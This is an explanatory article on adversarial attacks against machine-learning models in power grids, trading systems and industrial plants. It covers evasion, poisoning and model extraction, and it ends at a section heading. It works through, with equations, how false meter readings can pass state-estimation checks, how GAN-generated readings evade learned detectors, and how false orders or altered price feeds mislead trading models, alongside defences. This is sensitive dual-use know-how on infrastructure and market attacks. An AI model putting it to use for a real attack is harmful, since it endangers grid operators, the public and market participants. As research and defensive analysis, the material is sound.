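# Defending machine learning in power grids, trading and other critical systems against adversarial attack

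## Learned models in critical systems and how they are attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them. A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from data. Engineers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers so that the program's answers match known ones. In early work on email, researchers showed in 2004 that a spammer could get messages past a simple filter by changing some of the wording. About a decade later, researchers found a similar weakness in deep neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of this research, notes a widespread misconception that the field began with the discovery about neural networks.

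Power grids, financial markets and industrial plants now use learned models for routine work. Grid operators use them to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Britain's operator, for example, uses solar forecasts from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit whose model uses satellite images of cloud. Researchers have also applied machine learning to state estimation (computing a grid's voltages and angles from noisy meter readings) and to detecting falsified readings. The detectors listed in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) range from the perceptron, one of the oldest learning methods, to deep networks.

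Trading firms train models to predict short-term price moves, to turn news into buy or sell signals, and to split a large order into small pieces that move the price less. JPMorgan began using LOXM, an order-splitting program, for European share orders in 2017. Industrial plants usually use models to detect anomalies. A model learns the normal pattern of pressures, flows and temperatures, and an alarm sounds when live readings depart from it. GE Vernova's SmartSignal does this for turbines and pumps in power stations.

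### Training, gradients and the attacker's arithmetic

A model $f_\theta$ has adjustable numbers $\theta$, called weights. During training, a loss function $L$ measures how far the model's output $f_\theta(x)$ for an input $x$ is from the right answer $y$. For a demand forecast, the loss might be the squared difference between predicted and actual megawatts. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Training repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Inference is the later use of the model on new inputs, with the weights fixed.

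An attacker can turn the same calculus around, holding the weights fixed and taking the gradient with respect to the input. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L \cdot \delta .$$

Suppose no single input may move by more than $\varepsilon$. The loss then rises most if every input moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry, and the rise is about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute sensitivities. This one-step recipe is the Fast Gradient Sign Method. The sum explains why invisible changes can fool an image classifier. If each input has a sensitivity of 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, fifty inputs raise the loss by 0.05, while the roughly 150,000 numbers in a small colour photograph raise it by 150. (Real networks are not linear, so this is only a first approximation, but stronger attacks mostly repeat the step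 many times.)

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attack is assumed to make. A budget can cap the biggest change to any one input, the overall size of the change, or the number of inputs changed. For a grid, the number of inputs changed is often the more natural measure, since an intruder who has reached two substations can alter a few meter readings by a lot but none of the others.

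### What the attacker must control

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Three of its attack classes matter most for critical systems.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a deployed model so that it gives a wrong output, without altering the model's weights. The changed input is called an adversarial example.

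To carry out a poisoning attack, an attacker must control some of the training data, its labels, or the updates to the model. The attacker may aim to degrade the model's performance overall or only on chosen inputs. In a backdoor attack, which is a form of poisoning, the trained model errs whenever a planted pattern appears, so the attacker must control some training data and also some later inputs.

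Model extraction requires only query access, which is the ability to send inputs to a model and read its answers. With enough answers, an attacker can build a copy of the model. NIST classifies this as a privacy attack because the owner loses confidential information, but the attacker usually wants the copy for a further purpose, such as preparing evasion attacks to use against the original. This relies on transfer, which occurs when an attack prepared on one model also succeeds against another.

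Japan's AI Safety Institute has criticised the NIST scheme for listing the same technique more than once. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) points out that the scheme sorts attacks by goal, so model poisoning has three separate identifiers. Defining attacks by what the attacker controls mostly avoids this repetition.

What attackers know about a model is separate from what they control. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, its training data and any defence around it. A black-box attacker can at most query the model. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box assumptions are very strong, but keep them because testing against the worst case shows how vulnerable a system could be.

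Black-box attackers estimate the gradient from the model's scores, or search along the boundary between two answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that such attacks worked less well on live cloud services than the success rates above 95% in research papers had suggested. It attributes the difference to common mistakes in how those papers measured the attacks.

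A threat model gathers these assumptions into one statement. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) divides it into the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and goal. For a plant, it might specify that the attacker knows the detector's architecture but not its weights, can shift the readings of five of 200 sensors by up to 2%, and wants a rise in pressure to pass without an alarm. A claim that a learned model is robust means little without a threat model, because the same learned model can withstand this attacker and fail against one who can alter six sensors.

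### How critical systems differ from image benchmarks

Most of the research used photographs, where an attacker may set each pixel independently and succeeds once the label changes. Grid measurements depend on one another. Power flowing into a substation has to match power flowing out plus losses, so changing one reading makes it inconsistent with its neighbours unless they change too. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) explains why the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which early studies carried over from image research, is not effective here. The falsified readings have to pass both the learned detector and the older check for physically inconsistent data. They must also still do the damage the attacker wanted, but changes that hide the attack tend to weaken it.

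That makes evasion harder but not impossible. Researchers have modified a stronger optimisation attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, so that it passes the consistency check. *HKD-ACPA* (2026) reports that others have degraded renewable-energy forecasts and learned state estimation. Network security developed in the same way. Attacks borrowed from work on images produced impossible traffic, and later methods built the constraints of real traffic into the search.

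Nobody outside an exchange can edit its order book, the public list of waiting buy and sell orders, but any trader can add to it. An attacker's orders must be at permitted prices, and each one costs the attacker money if somebody accepts it. However, a single misleading order or false headline reaches every firm's model at the same moment, whereas an altered photograph usually reaches only one classifier.

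Models in these systems also change often, which can make poisoning easier but may make evasion harder. Plant detectors need frequent retraining because normal readings drift as equipment ages. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the system is collecting new training data, so that the detector learns to treat them as normal and raises no alarm during the real attack later. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that a detector that keeps changing is especially hard to evade, because an input prepared against one version ends up facing another.

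False alarms limit what a defender can do. A detector that checks the grid once a minute and wrongly flags 1% of normal snapshots gives about fourteen false alarms a day, and operators will soon ignore it. The same 1% error rate would be excellent on an image benchmark. Vassilev and colleagues add that anomaly detectors need very low rates of both false alarms and missed attacks, and that trying to achieve both makes the models more susceptible to adversarial attack.

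Many of these systems also act too quickly for a defence that is slow or that refers every doubtful case to a person. A trading program can send many orders before a supervisor has read the first warning, and its sales lower the prices that other programs take as input. When a power line trips, its load shifts onto neighbouring lines within seconds. Even across industry in general, 35.8% of the practitioners in the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues needed results in real time, and only 11% said that their application was not time-critical at all.

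About half of those practitioners worked with between 10 and 1,000 input features, far fewer than an image has. This may favour the defender, because an attacker has fewer small changes to combine. Whether it makes such models noticeably safer is an open question, and Grosse and colleagues knew of no study that had examined small feature sets with many samples in depth.

### How often such attacks happen outside the laboratory

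Learned models are rarely attacked, as far as anyone has documented. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever met a circumvention of their AI systems, and 17.3% had. Most of their replies described data breaches or stolen computing power, or were too vague to classify. Five replies, or 3.6% of the sample, described evasion or poisoning, and two of those five respondents doubted that anyone had acted on purpose. In the most detailed case, workers hired to label training data feared that automation would replace them, and stalled or sabotaged the labelling.

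Limited access is part of the explanation. In the 2023 survey of 271 participants, only 4.1% reported that outsiders could reach both the model and its inputs, as white-box evasion requires. The figure rose to 34.6% for attacks that do not require seeing inside the model. Roughly 16% of participants allowed fewer than 100 queries, and another 16% allowed any number. Many published attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and 4.8% of participants reported a limit in that range. Outsiders could access the training data in 6.6% of cases, although over 40% of participants who kept theirs closed had drawn part of it from public sources. These answers cover only the access that practitioners know about, so they leave out break-ins and bribed employees.

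In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, the best-known statement of the sceptical case, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers use simple tactics and that practitioners have reasonably given adversarial defences a low priority. Presenting the work in February 2023, they reported that they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident stemming from adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined a phishing-page detector that a security company was using. In July 2022 it had marked about 9,000 pages as uncertain (NIST's account gives 4,600). Most were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest they found old tricks, such as cropping, masking or blurring a company's logo.

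Their explanation is that attackers use whichever working method takes the fewest resources, and relying on expertise often takes fewer than optimisation. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on what they knew about phishing and needed 320 and 608 queries. Still, the talk's closing answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

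Other documented cases fit the pattern. The identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's filter. The more technical cases in NIST's account were demonstrations. In one, researchers trained a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used it to get past the original. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) objects more generally that academics carried out many of the supposedly real-world attacks without malice, and that it is unclear who else would want to. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviewed cases from the same public catalogue, MITRE ATLAS, and found that a successful attacker typically starts by finding a way to query the model without limit.

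Newer evidence has not changed the conclusions much. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compiled 32 AI security incidents from earlier and new reports, many of which resulted from neglect of ordinary security practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients against an intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim and does not search for new evidence.

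None of these surveys, case reviews and incident searches records a gradient-based attack on a working grid or trading model, but they could have missed one. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, compared nine incident databases, with counts updated to July 2026, and found that few cover AI security and most depend on media articles, so an attack that a utility or trading firm kept quiet would be missing. The practitioner surveys also include few people from these sectors. About 5% of respondents in each worked in finance and insurance (seven people in the first and thirteen in the second), and neither survey lists power companies among its groups. Phishing is also a poor guide to the economics of attacking a grid, because a hostile state might pay for an expensive method if the cheap ones failed.

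Attackers also don't need gradients to do harm. People have deceived trading programs with false orders and false news. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an adversary who follows the same search as a gradient attack but picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best. A defence that works only by hiding the gradient would do little against such an attack.

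## False measurements and learned detectors in power grids

The best-known attack on a power grid's data targets state estimation and needs neither gradients nor a learned model. Researchers later added learned detectors, largely to catch what the older checks on the estimate miss.

### How operators estimate the state of a grid

A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect to the grid. The voltage at each bus rises and falls as a wave, and the phase angle measures how far the wave at one bus runs ahead of or behind the wave at another. Power flows along a line from the bus that is ahead to the bus that is behind, and a bigger difference in angle means a bigger flow. An operator who knows the voltage and angle at every bus can work out the flow on every line, including lines without a meter. Operators use these flows to judge whether the grid would survive the loss of a line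 or a power station.

The simplest version, the DC model, treats flows as proportional to differences in angle:

$$z = Hx + e .$$

Here $z$ holds the $m$ meter readings, $x$ the $n$ unknown angles and $e$ the meter errors. The matrix $H$ depends on which buses the lines connect and on the lines' electrical properties. There are more readings than unknowns, so in practice no set of angles fits all of them exactly. Weighted least squares picks the angles that minimise

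$$J(x) = \sum_i \frac{(z_i - (Hx)_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the typical error of meter $i$, so that accurate meters count for more. The solution is $\hat{x} = (H^\top W H)^{-1} H^\top W z$, with the values $1/\sigma_i^2$ on the diagonal of $W$.

The residual $z - H\hat{x}$ is the gap between the readings and the values the estimated state implies. If meter errors follow a normal distribution, $J(\hat{x})$ follows a chi-square distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom, where $m-n$ is the number of readings beyond the minimum needed to estimate the state. The operator picks a false-alarm rate, such as 1%, and raises an alarm when $J$ exceeds the matching threshold. This chi-square test works well for detecting a broken meter because its reading usually disagrees with those around it.

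Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can make false readings agree. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimated angles by $c$ and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The estimate is a linear function of the readings, so it moves from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + c$. The new residual is

$$z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x},$$

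which is the old residual. $J$ does not change either, however large $c$ is. In simulations of a standard 300-bus test grid with 1,122 meters, ten false readings were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one chosen angle.

### A three-bus example

Suppose a grid has three buses with a line between each pair. Each line has a susceptance of 10, meaning it carries 10 units of power per radian of angle difference. One unit is 100 megawatts. The true flows are 0.2 from bus 1 to bus 2, 0.5 from bus 1 to bus 3 and 0.3 from bus 2 to bus 3. Each line has one meter with a typical error of 0.01, but the actual errors at this moment are zero, to keep the arithmetic simple.

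Bus 1 is the reference, so there are two unknown angles and three readings. That leaves one degree of freedom, for which the 99% threshold is 6.63. The spare reading allows one check, that $P_{13}$ equals $P_{12} + P_{23}$.

| Readings | $P_{12}$ | $P_{13}$ | $P_{23}$ | Test value $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| $P_{12}$ raised alone | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | about 33 |
| $P_{12}$ raised, $P_{23}$ lowered | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

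Raising $P_{12}$ alone throws the check off by 0.1. Least squares spreads the mismatch evenly, which leaves a residual of 0.033 on every line, or 3.33 times the meter noise. The squares of these three ratios add up to $3 \times 3.33^2 \approx 33$, far over the threshold. All three residuals are the same size, so the operator can tell that a reading is wrong but not which one.

Raising $P_{12}$ by 0.1 and lowering $P_{23}$ by 0.1 passes the check perfectly, because this is the attack $a = Hc$, where $c$ shifts the angle at bus 2 by −0.01 radians. The operator now believes that bus 2 is consuming 10 megawatts, when it is really supplying 10, and that the line from bus 1 to bus 2 is carrying 50% more power than it really is.

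The test also misses a small error in a single reading. In this example, the error must be less than about 0.045, or four and a half times the meter noise. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011), a longer version of the first paper, extends the attack to exploit this tolerance as well.

### What the attacker needs, and which meters to protect

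The 2011 version also describes obstacles to the attack. An attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which normally only the control centre has and which often changes because of maintenance and equipment failures. Operators can also change line properties on purpose to make an attacker's knowledge out of date. Many of the meters are inside guarded substations. Experienced staff may notice something odd even when no alarm sounds.

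The DC model is also limited because real power flows follow nonlinear equations, known as the AC model. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, tested DC-designed attacks against a full AC estimator on a 14-bus grid. The chi-square test caught the attacks until the attacker knew somewhere between half and all of the grid's layout. The nonlinearity makes the attack harder but does not prevent it, since an attacker with exact knowledge of the AC equations moved one angle by 4 degrees without triggering an alarm.

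An operator can block this attack by securing enough meters. An attacker cannot change the readings of secured meters, so the matching entries of $Hc$ must be zero. If the secured meters determine every angle by themselves, the only solution is $c = 0$, and no false data can leave the residual unchanged. The smallest such set has one meter per unknown angle. In the three-bus grid, any two of the three meters are enough. Securing only $P_{13}$ would not stop the attack in the table, which does not alter that reading.

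In the 300-bus grid, the operator would have to secure at least 299 of the 1,122 meters, a little over a quarter, along with their communication links. If the operator secures only the minimum and one of those meters fails, or its line goes out of service, at least one angle depends on unprotected readings again. Protecting fewer meters can still be worthwhile, because it forces the attacker to reach particular ones.

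### What learned detectors add

The chi-square test checks only whether the readings agree with one another. Readings can agree perfectly and still describe something absurd, such as a small town doubling its demand at three in the morning. A detector trained on past readings can learn which states are usual, and flag an attack because the state it imitates is strange. Some detectors look at how readings change over time. Others are graph networks, whose internal connections follow the grid's own lines. (All of them depend on clean history, which a poisoning attacker would try to corrupt.)

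Researchers trying to get past both the learned detector and the chi-square test usually search over the angle error $c$ instead of the readings. Every candidate $Hc$ leaves the residual unchanged, so the search only has to find one that the learned detector scores as normal.

Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, tried such a search on four simulated grids with 14 to 300 buses, and ordinary neural networks classified only 30–40% of the attack samples correctly. Adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs with their correct labels, raised this to 59–64%. Their defence, which appends made-up inputs, drawn anew each time, to each set of readings, scored 92–96%.

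That last figure probably far overstates the protection a real defender would get. The attacker in these tests knew the model and its training data but not the padding, and the paper leaves adaptive attacks to future work. Padding the input with zeros, which adds no randomness, scored nearly the same, at 93–95%. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the attacker's ignorance of the padding, which a real defender could not count on for long.

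Learned detectors can also miss an attack because it barely changes the readings. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, study angle errors for which $Hc$ is close to zero. If the two lines at bus 2 in the example had a susceptance of 0.1 instead of 10, the same shift of 0.01 radians would change the readings by only 0.001, a tenth of the meter noise. Li and colleagues designed a detector for this case and report that it beat several standard ones on grids of 14 to 118 buses. It's less clear how much damage such attacks could do. An error that barely changes the metered flows also barely changes the operator's estimate of those flows, so the harm would have to come through unmetered lines or through decisions that use the angles directly.

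### An attack that learns the physics from data

The attacks so far assume that the attacker knows $H$ or something close to it. Islam, Kurban and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (November 2026). They simulated the 300-bus grid with a year of hourly demand from PJM, a US regional grid operator, and put sensors at 87 buses. The attacker controlled 9, 26, 52 or all 87 sensors, saw only those sensors' readings, and had no access to the grid model or the detectors.

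The method first fits a simple linear model to past readings, relating power flows to angles and voltages. It then trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is two neural networks trained against each other. The generator proposes changes to the live readings, and the critic learns to distinguish altered readings from genuine ones. Training penalises the generator for changes that the critic detects and for changes that break the fitted relations. Each altered reading stays within its sensor's historical range.

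| Sensors controlled | Mean evasion of ten detectors | Load misperception |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.35% | 16.14% |
| 30% | 87.88% | 19.73% |
| 60% | 88.56% | 22.83% |
| 100% | 78.31% | 30.55% |
| Mean | 84.28% | 22.31% |

Load misperception is the sum of the absolute errors in estimated demand at every bus, divided by total demand. Its mean was 22.31%, or about 4.11 gigawatts. Errors at different buses mostly cancelled, so the estimate of total demand was off by an average of only about 15 megawatts in either direction. Because the attack mainly shifts estimated demand from some buses to others, a check on the total would miss it.

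The best of the seven rival attacks, a gradient method, had an evasion rate of 57.08%. The ten detectors had trained on labelled examples of all eight attacks, so the new attack did not succeed because it was unfamiliar. The new attack also passed the chi-square test 83.45% of the time. The sensors were at the smallest set of buses that covered the grid, which probably left few spare readings to check the false ones against.

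The attack evaded a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) about 94% of the time. It did worst against physics-informed graph networks, which also receive as input how far the readings depart from the power-flow equations. It evaded the strongest of these 73.80% of the time on average, and about 64% of the time when the attacker controlled every sensor and made larger changes. The physics-informed detectors were far better against older attacks. The gradient method, for example, evaded a plain graph network 90% of the time and its physics-informed version 12% of the time.

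Islam and colleagues ran all their experiments offline on one simulated grid and did not simulate how operators would respond to false information about the grid. They set the detectors to a 5% false-alarm rate, which is too high for a control room. Lowering it to a tolerable rate would let even more attacks through.

### The noise that generated readings lack

A month earlier, *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) had reported a weakness in many attacks of this family. When a neural network replaces the real readings with generated ones, the generated readings contain too little noise.

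The reason lies in how such networks train. A network that minimises squared error does best by giving the average of all the readings that could go with its input $u$:

$$G^*(u) = \mathbb{E}[z \mid u] = \mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[e \mid u],$$

where $h$ is the nonlinear AC counterpart of $H$. The first term is the predictable behaviour of the grid, which the network can learn. The second is the meter noise, and whatever part of it the input does not predict averages out to zero. The generated readings therefore follow the grid's regular patterns but lack most of the random scatter of real meters.

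The attacks' unusually low noise is hard to see in the raw readings, because daily swings in demand are much larger than the noise. It is easier to see in the residuals from state estimation, which changes in the grid's state hardly affect. On a 118-bus grid, the median value of $J$ was 355 for normal readings and between 8 and 16 for the attacks. The usual chi-square test raises an alarm only when $J$ is too high, so it doesn't flag readings that fit unnaturally well.

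The remedy is a two-sided test, in which the operator computes $J$ for a set of normal snapshots (1,200 in the study) and raises an alarm when a new value falls below the 2.5th percentile of those values or above the 97.5th. The test needs no examples of attacks and adds less than a microsecond of computing per snapshot. Liu and colleagues tried it on three published attacks, one of them from their own earlier work. It caught 89–93% of the false snapshots on a 14-bus grid and 99% on the 118-bus grid, with false alarms at about 4%. The usual test caught between 1% and 5% of the false snapshots, about the same rate at which it flagged normal readings.

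They also checked whether an attacker could evade detection by stopping training early. As the network trains, its readings go from fitting badly to fitting too well, so $J$ passes through the normal range on the way. But the values of $J$ were widely scattered at that stage, and many were still high enough for the usual test to catch. Once the usual test's detection rate had dropped to 6% or less, the two-sided test's rate was at least 73%.

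Noise in real meters may not follow the normal distribution used in the simulations. When the team tried other kinds of noise, detection fell to between 70% and 88%, and was lowest with correlated noise. A classifier trained on the full list of residuals, with only 100 labelled attack samples, still detected about 99% of attacks but gave false alarms 6–10% of the time. Off-the-shelf outlier detectors caught at most 6% of attacks using the same residuals, because they flag values far from normal and treat very small residuals as especially normal.

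The study doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the test. An obvious way to adapt would be to put artificial noise back into the generated readings. Liu and colleagues leave attackers who restore normal residual statistics to future work. Until someone tests such attacks, the 99% figure applies only to attackers who don't know about the test or ignore it.

The test also covers only attacks that replace readings. An attack that adds a change to live readings keeps their real noise. The original attack, $a = Hc$, leaves $J$ unchanged, so a lower threshold cannot detect it. The physics-constrained GAN also alters live readings, and there is no particular reason to expect its residuals to be too small.

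### How stricter evaluation changes the picture

How researchers split their data can also inflate detection rates. Hoque and colleagues examined this in November 2026 with 1,529 half-second windows of grid measurements and network traffic, covering normal operation and five kinds of attack. They used a random forest as the detector and scored it by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each class and averages those scores across classes, with 1 being perfect.

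Shuffling the windows before splitting them into training and test sets gave the detector a score of 0.96. But neighbouring windows are nearly identical, so shuffling puts near-copies of the test data into the training set, a fault called leakage. Keeping blocks of time together lowered the score to 0.93. Training only on the past and testing on what came next, at eight successive points, gave an average of 0.88, and a single test on the final quarter of the data gave 0.80. Four other kinds of model showed similar drops. The choice between shuffled and chronological testing affected the score more than the choice among the competitive models.

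Even 0.80 may overstate the detector's performance, because the detector may partly have learned to recognise recording sessions. Each attack in the data comes from its own session, and the detector relied most on the number and total size of network packets. Islam and colleagues avoided the worst of the leakage by splitting their year of data into contiguous blocks, but they did not test only on data recorded after the training data, so their detectors faced less drift than deployed ones would.

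Hoque and colleagues then attacked a detector on a simulated 14-bus grid, searching over $c$ so that every false reading obeyed the DC equations. The detector's catch rate fell to 26%. Training on such attacks raised it to 53% but slightly worsened performance on unattacked data. They conclude that grids need other kinds of defence, including ones backed by mathematical proof.

Some failures come from the data a detector receives, and a better model cannot fix them. On real substation traffic, a detector given only message headers caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports but only 11% of those that changed a reported value, because the header doesn't contain the value. In simulation, a detector given both headers and residuals caught all the value changes made without knowledge of the grid, but only 6% of attacks of the form $a = Hc$, the same as its false-alarm rate. The most exposed attacker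 had partial knowledge of the grid and made large changes that were not quite consistent with each other.

Comparing the estimated state with its history can catch some of the remaining attacks. One common test forecasts each angle from its recent trend and flags large deviations from the forecast. It catches sudden shifts, but an attacker can increase the error so slowly that the forecast adapts to it. When the angle error grew by 0.02 degrees per step on the 14-bus grid, this test caught 10% of attacks. A second test learns which combinations of angles and voltages are normal and measures how far the current estimate is from them. That distance depends on the size of the error, not on how gradually it grew, and the test caught all 50 of the slow attacks. On the 118-bus grid, the second test caught 48% and the forecasting test caught 14%.

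An attacker could evade the second test by shifting many buses together in a normal-looking pattern, but it is hard to achieve a precise goal this way. Hoque and colleagues calculate that for an error at a single chosen bus, on average 88% of the change falls outside the normal patterns.

### Load forecasters and substation detectors

State estimation can use physical equations to check one reading against another. A demand forecaster has weaker protection because some of its inputs come from outside the grid. Suppose a model has learned that each extra degree on a hot afternoon adds 300 megawatts of air conditioning. A weather feed that reads two degrees too low would lower the forecast by 600 megawatts, and the operator may schedule too few power stations. Residual tests on the meters would not detect the error. The natural check is to compare several independent weather services. Researchers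 had begun to study adversarial attacks on load forecasters by 2019.

Protective relays in substations disconnect a line when its current gets dangerously high, so an attacker who can feed a relay a false high current can switch off a healthy line. *Evasive attacks against autoencoder-based cyberattack detection systems in power systems* (Khaw, Abiri Jahromi and colleagues, 2024) tests a learned detector for these false signals. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and then rebuilds it. It is bad at rebuilding signals unlike those it trained on, so a large rebuilding error suggests that a current signal is fake. In the paper's tests, the detector caught all the attacks that were not designed to evade it, with no false alarms.

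An attacker who knew the detector's weights then beat it every time. The attacker adjusts a fake fault step by step until the autoencoder can reconstruct it well, while keeping the current high enough to trip the relay. A fault simulated on a much smaller and quite different grid worked as the starting signal, but normal current scaled up to a dangerous level never became convincing. The attacker therefore needed complete information about the detector but little about the substation.

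Khaw and colleagues doubt that adversarial training, the usual remedy, would transfer easily to an autoencoder, because it relies on labelled attacks and an autoencoder trains without labels. They recommend keeping the detector's design and weights confidential, which works only while the attacker cannot build a good enough copy.

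## False orders and false news aimed at trading models

A trading model takes much of its input from public sources. One of the most important is the order book, which anyone with a brokerage account can add to. An attacker who wants to mislead a grid operator, by contrast, has to break into meters or their communication links.

### How a price model reads the order book

A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a number of shares at a stated price or better. The order book shows the total number of shares in waiting limit orders at each price. A trade happens when the highest buying price meets the lowest selling price. Orders priced further from these two may wait a long time or never trade.

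A price-prediction model reads the book as a rapid series of snapshots. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, reduced each snapshot to one number, the average of the ten best buying and ten best selling prices, weighted by size:

$$A = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the number of shares waiting at price $p_i$. Each input to their models was one minute of these averages, taken every hundredth of a second. The models predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay roughly the same over the next ten seconds.

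If an order book holds $S$ shares at a share-weighted average price of $A$, a new order for $q$ shares at price $p$ moves the average by $q(p-A)/(S+q)$. Suppose 1,000 shares are waiting at each of four prices, with buyers at \$9.98 and \$9.99 and sellers at \$10.01 and \$10.02, so the average is \$10.00. An order to sell 400 shares at \$10.01 raises the average by 0.09 cents. The same order at \$10.02 raises it by 0.18 cents and is less likely to trade, so an attacker who places orders further from the average takes less risk and has more influence on a model that uses the average as an input.

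An attacker who places false orders risks having one accepted, has to allow for how other traders react, and needs enough money to back every order.

### Orders chosen by gradient

Goldblum and colleagues built a differentiable simulation of the order book, which let them calculate how each added order would change a model's prediction. An added order stays in the simulated book until a trade happens at its price, and then counts as filled. They used recorded Nasdaq data from 2019 for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia, and capped the total value of the attacker's orders at \$100,000.

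The models were right 34–37% of the time, against 33% for guessing. That edge is small, but profitable price models often beat simple baselines by only a few points. On Ford shares, the attack cut a standard neural network's accuracy from 36.6% to 7.2%. The orders in a successful attack were worth about \$24,000 on average and made up 0.4% of the shares on the book. They cost the attacker less than a dollar on average before fees, because few traded within the minute. Random orders worth over \$2 million lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points.

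Nvidia was much harder to attack than Ford, with the same kind of network losing only 8 points. Nvidia shares cost about \$180 each, compared with \$9 for Ford, and traded less, so an attacker could adjust the average only in coarse steps.

This version of the attack is unrealistic because it assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights, sees the whole minute before placing the first order, and knows which prediction would be correct. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also used past data to compute a single sequence of orders meant to produce a chosen prediction, then replayed it on new data. They counted how often it worked on inputs that the model had classified correctly and that did not already belong to the target class.

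Sequences prepared on one model also fooled others, though success rates varied. On Ford data, a sequence prepared on the standard network fooled that network 36% of the time, a linear model 12% and an LSTM (a network designed for sequences) 40%. A sequence prepared on the linear model fooled the LSTM 31% of the time. The LSTM had resisted the direct gradient attack better than the other two models, but transferred sequences still fooled it, so its apparent robustness probably came from gradients that were hard to use.

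The simulation replays a recorded market, so the other traders never respond to the false orders. It also measures wrong predictions rather than the attacker's profit. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) simulates a market with 40 investors and a market maker, a trader who continuously offers to buy and sell and earns the difference between the two prices. The attacker could not see the market maker's rules, so it prepared its orders on a surrogate model, its own stand-in for the target. The market maker's median profit fell to 92% of its normal level, but random orders alone lowered it to 95%. The attacker lost money on average, and the ordinary investors gained.

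### A false price feed prepared in advance

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who places no orders but alters the price data on its way to the trading program, either by intercepting the connection or by controlling the broker that supplies the data. This is closer to falsifying meter readings than to trading.

The attacker can't know the next price in time to design a change for it, so the method uses one small pattern of changes that works on almost any input. Nehemya and colleagues computed this pattern from 120 samples covering three days in January 2018 and tested it on the following six weeks. Their three models used 25 minutes of prices to predict whether a share would rise or fall over the next five minutes, and were right about two-thirds of the time on unaltered data.

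The changes averaged 0.02% of the share price, or about 27 cents on an \$1,100 share. With these changes, the models predicted a rise on more than 92% of inputs. Half of the test cases were real rises, so the fair baseline is roughly 50%. The attack was weakest in the week of 2–8 February, when the market fell sharply. A pattern prepared on one model worked almost as well on the other two, with success rates of 93–95% for IBM and Apple shares. Nehemya and colleagues think much of this transfer occurred because all three models used the same code to turn prices into input features. Firms that write their own code for this step would probably be less exposed.

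They also say the order-book attack of Goldblum and colleagues works only on shares with low trading volume, because a busy book can change completely before the attacker's orders arrive. But Goldblum and colleagues found that heavily traded, cheap shares were easier to attack. Neither team attacked a live market, and a replayed market has no delay between deciding on an order and placing it, so they could both be right.

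### The traders who learned a pricing program's habits

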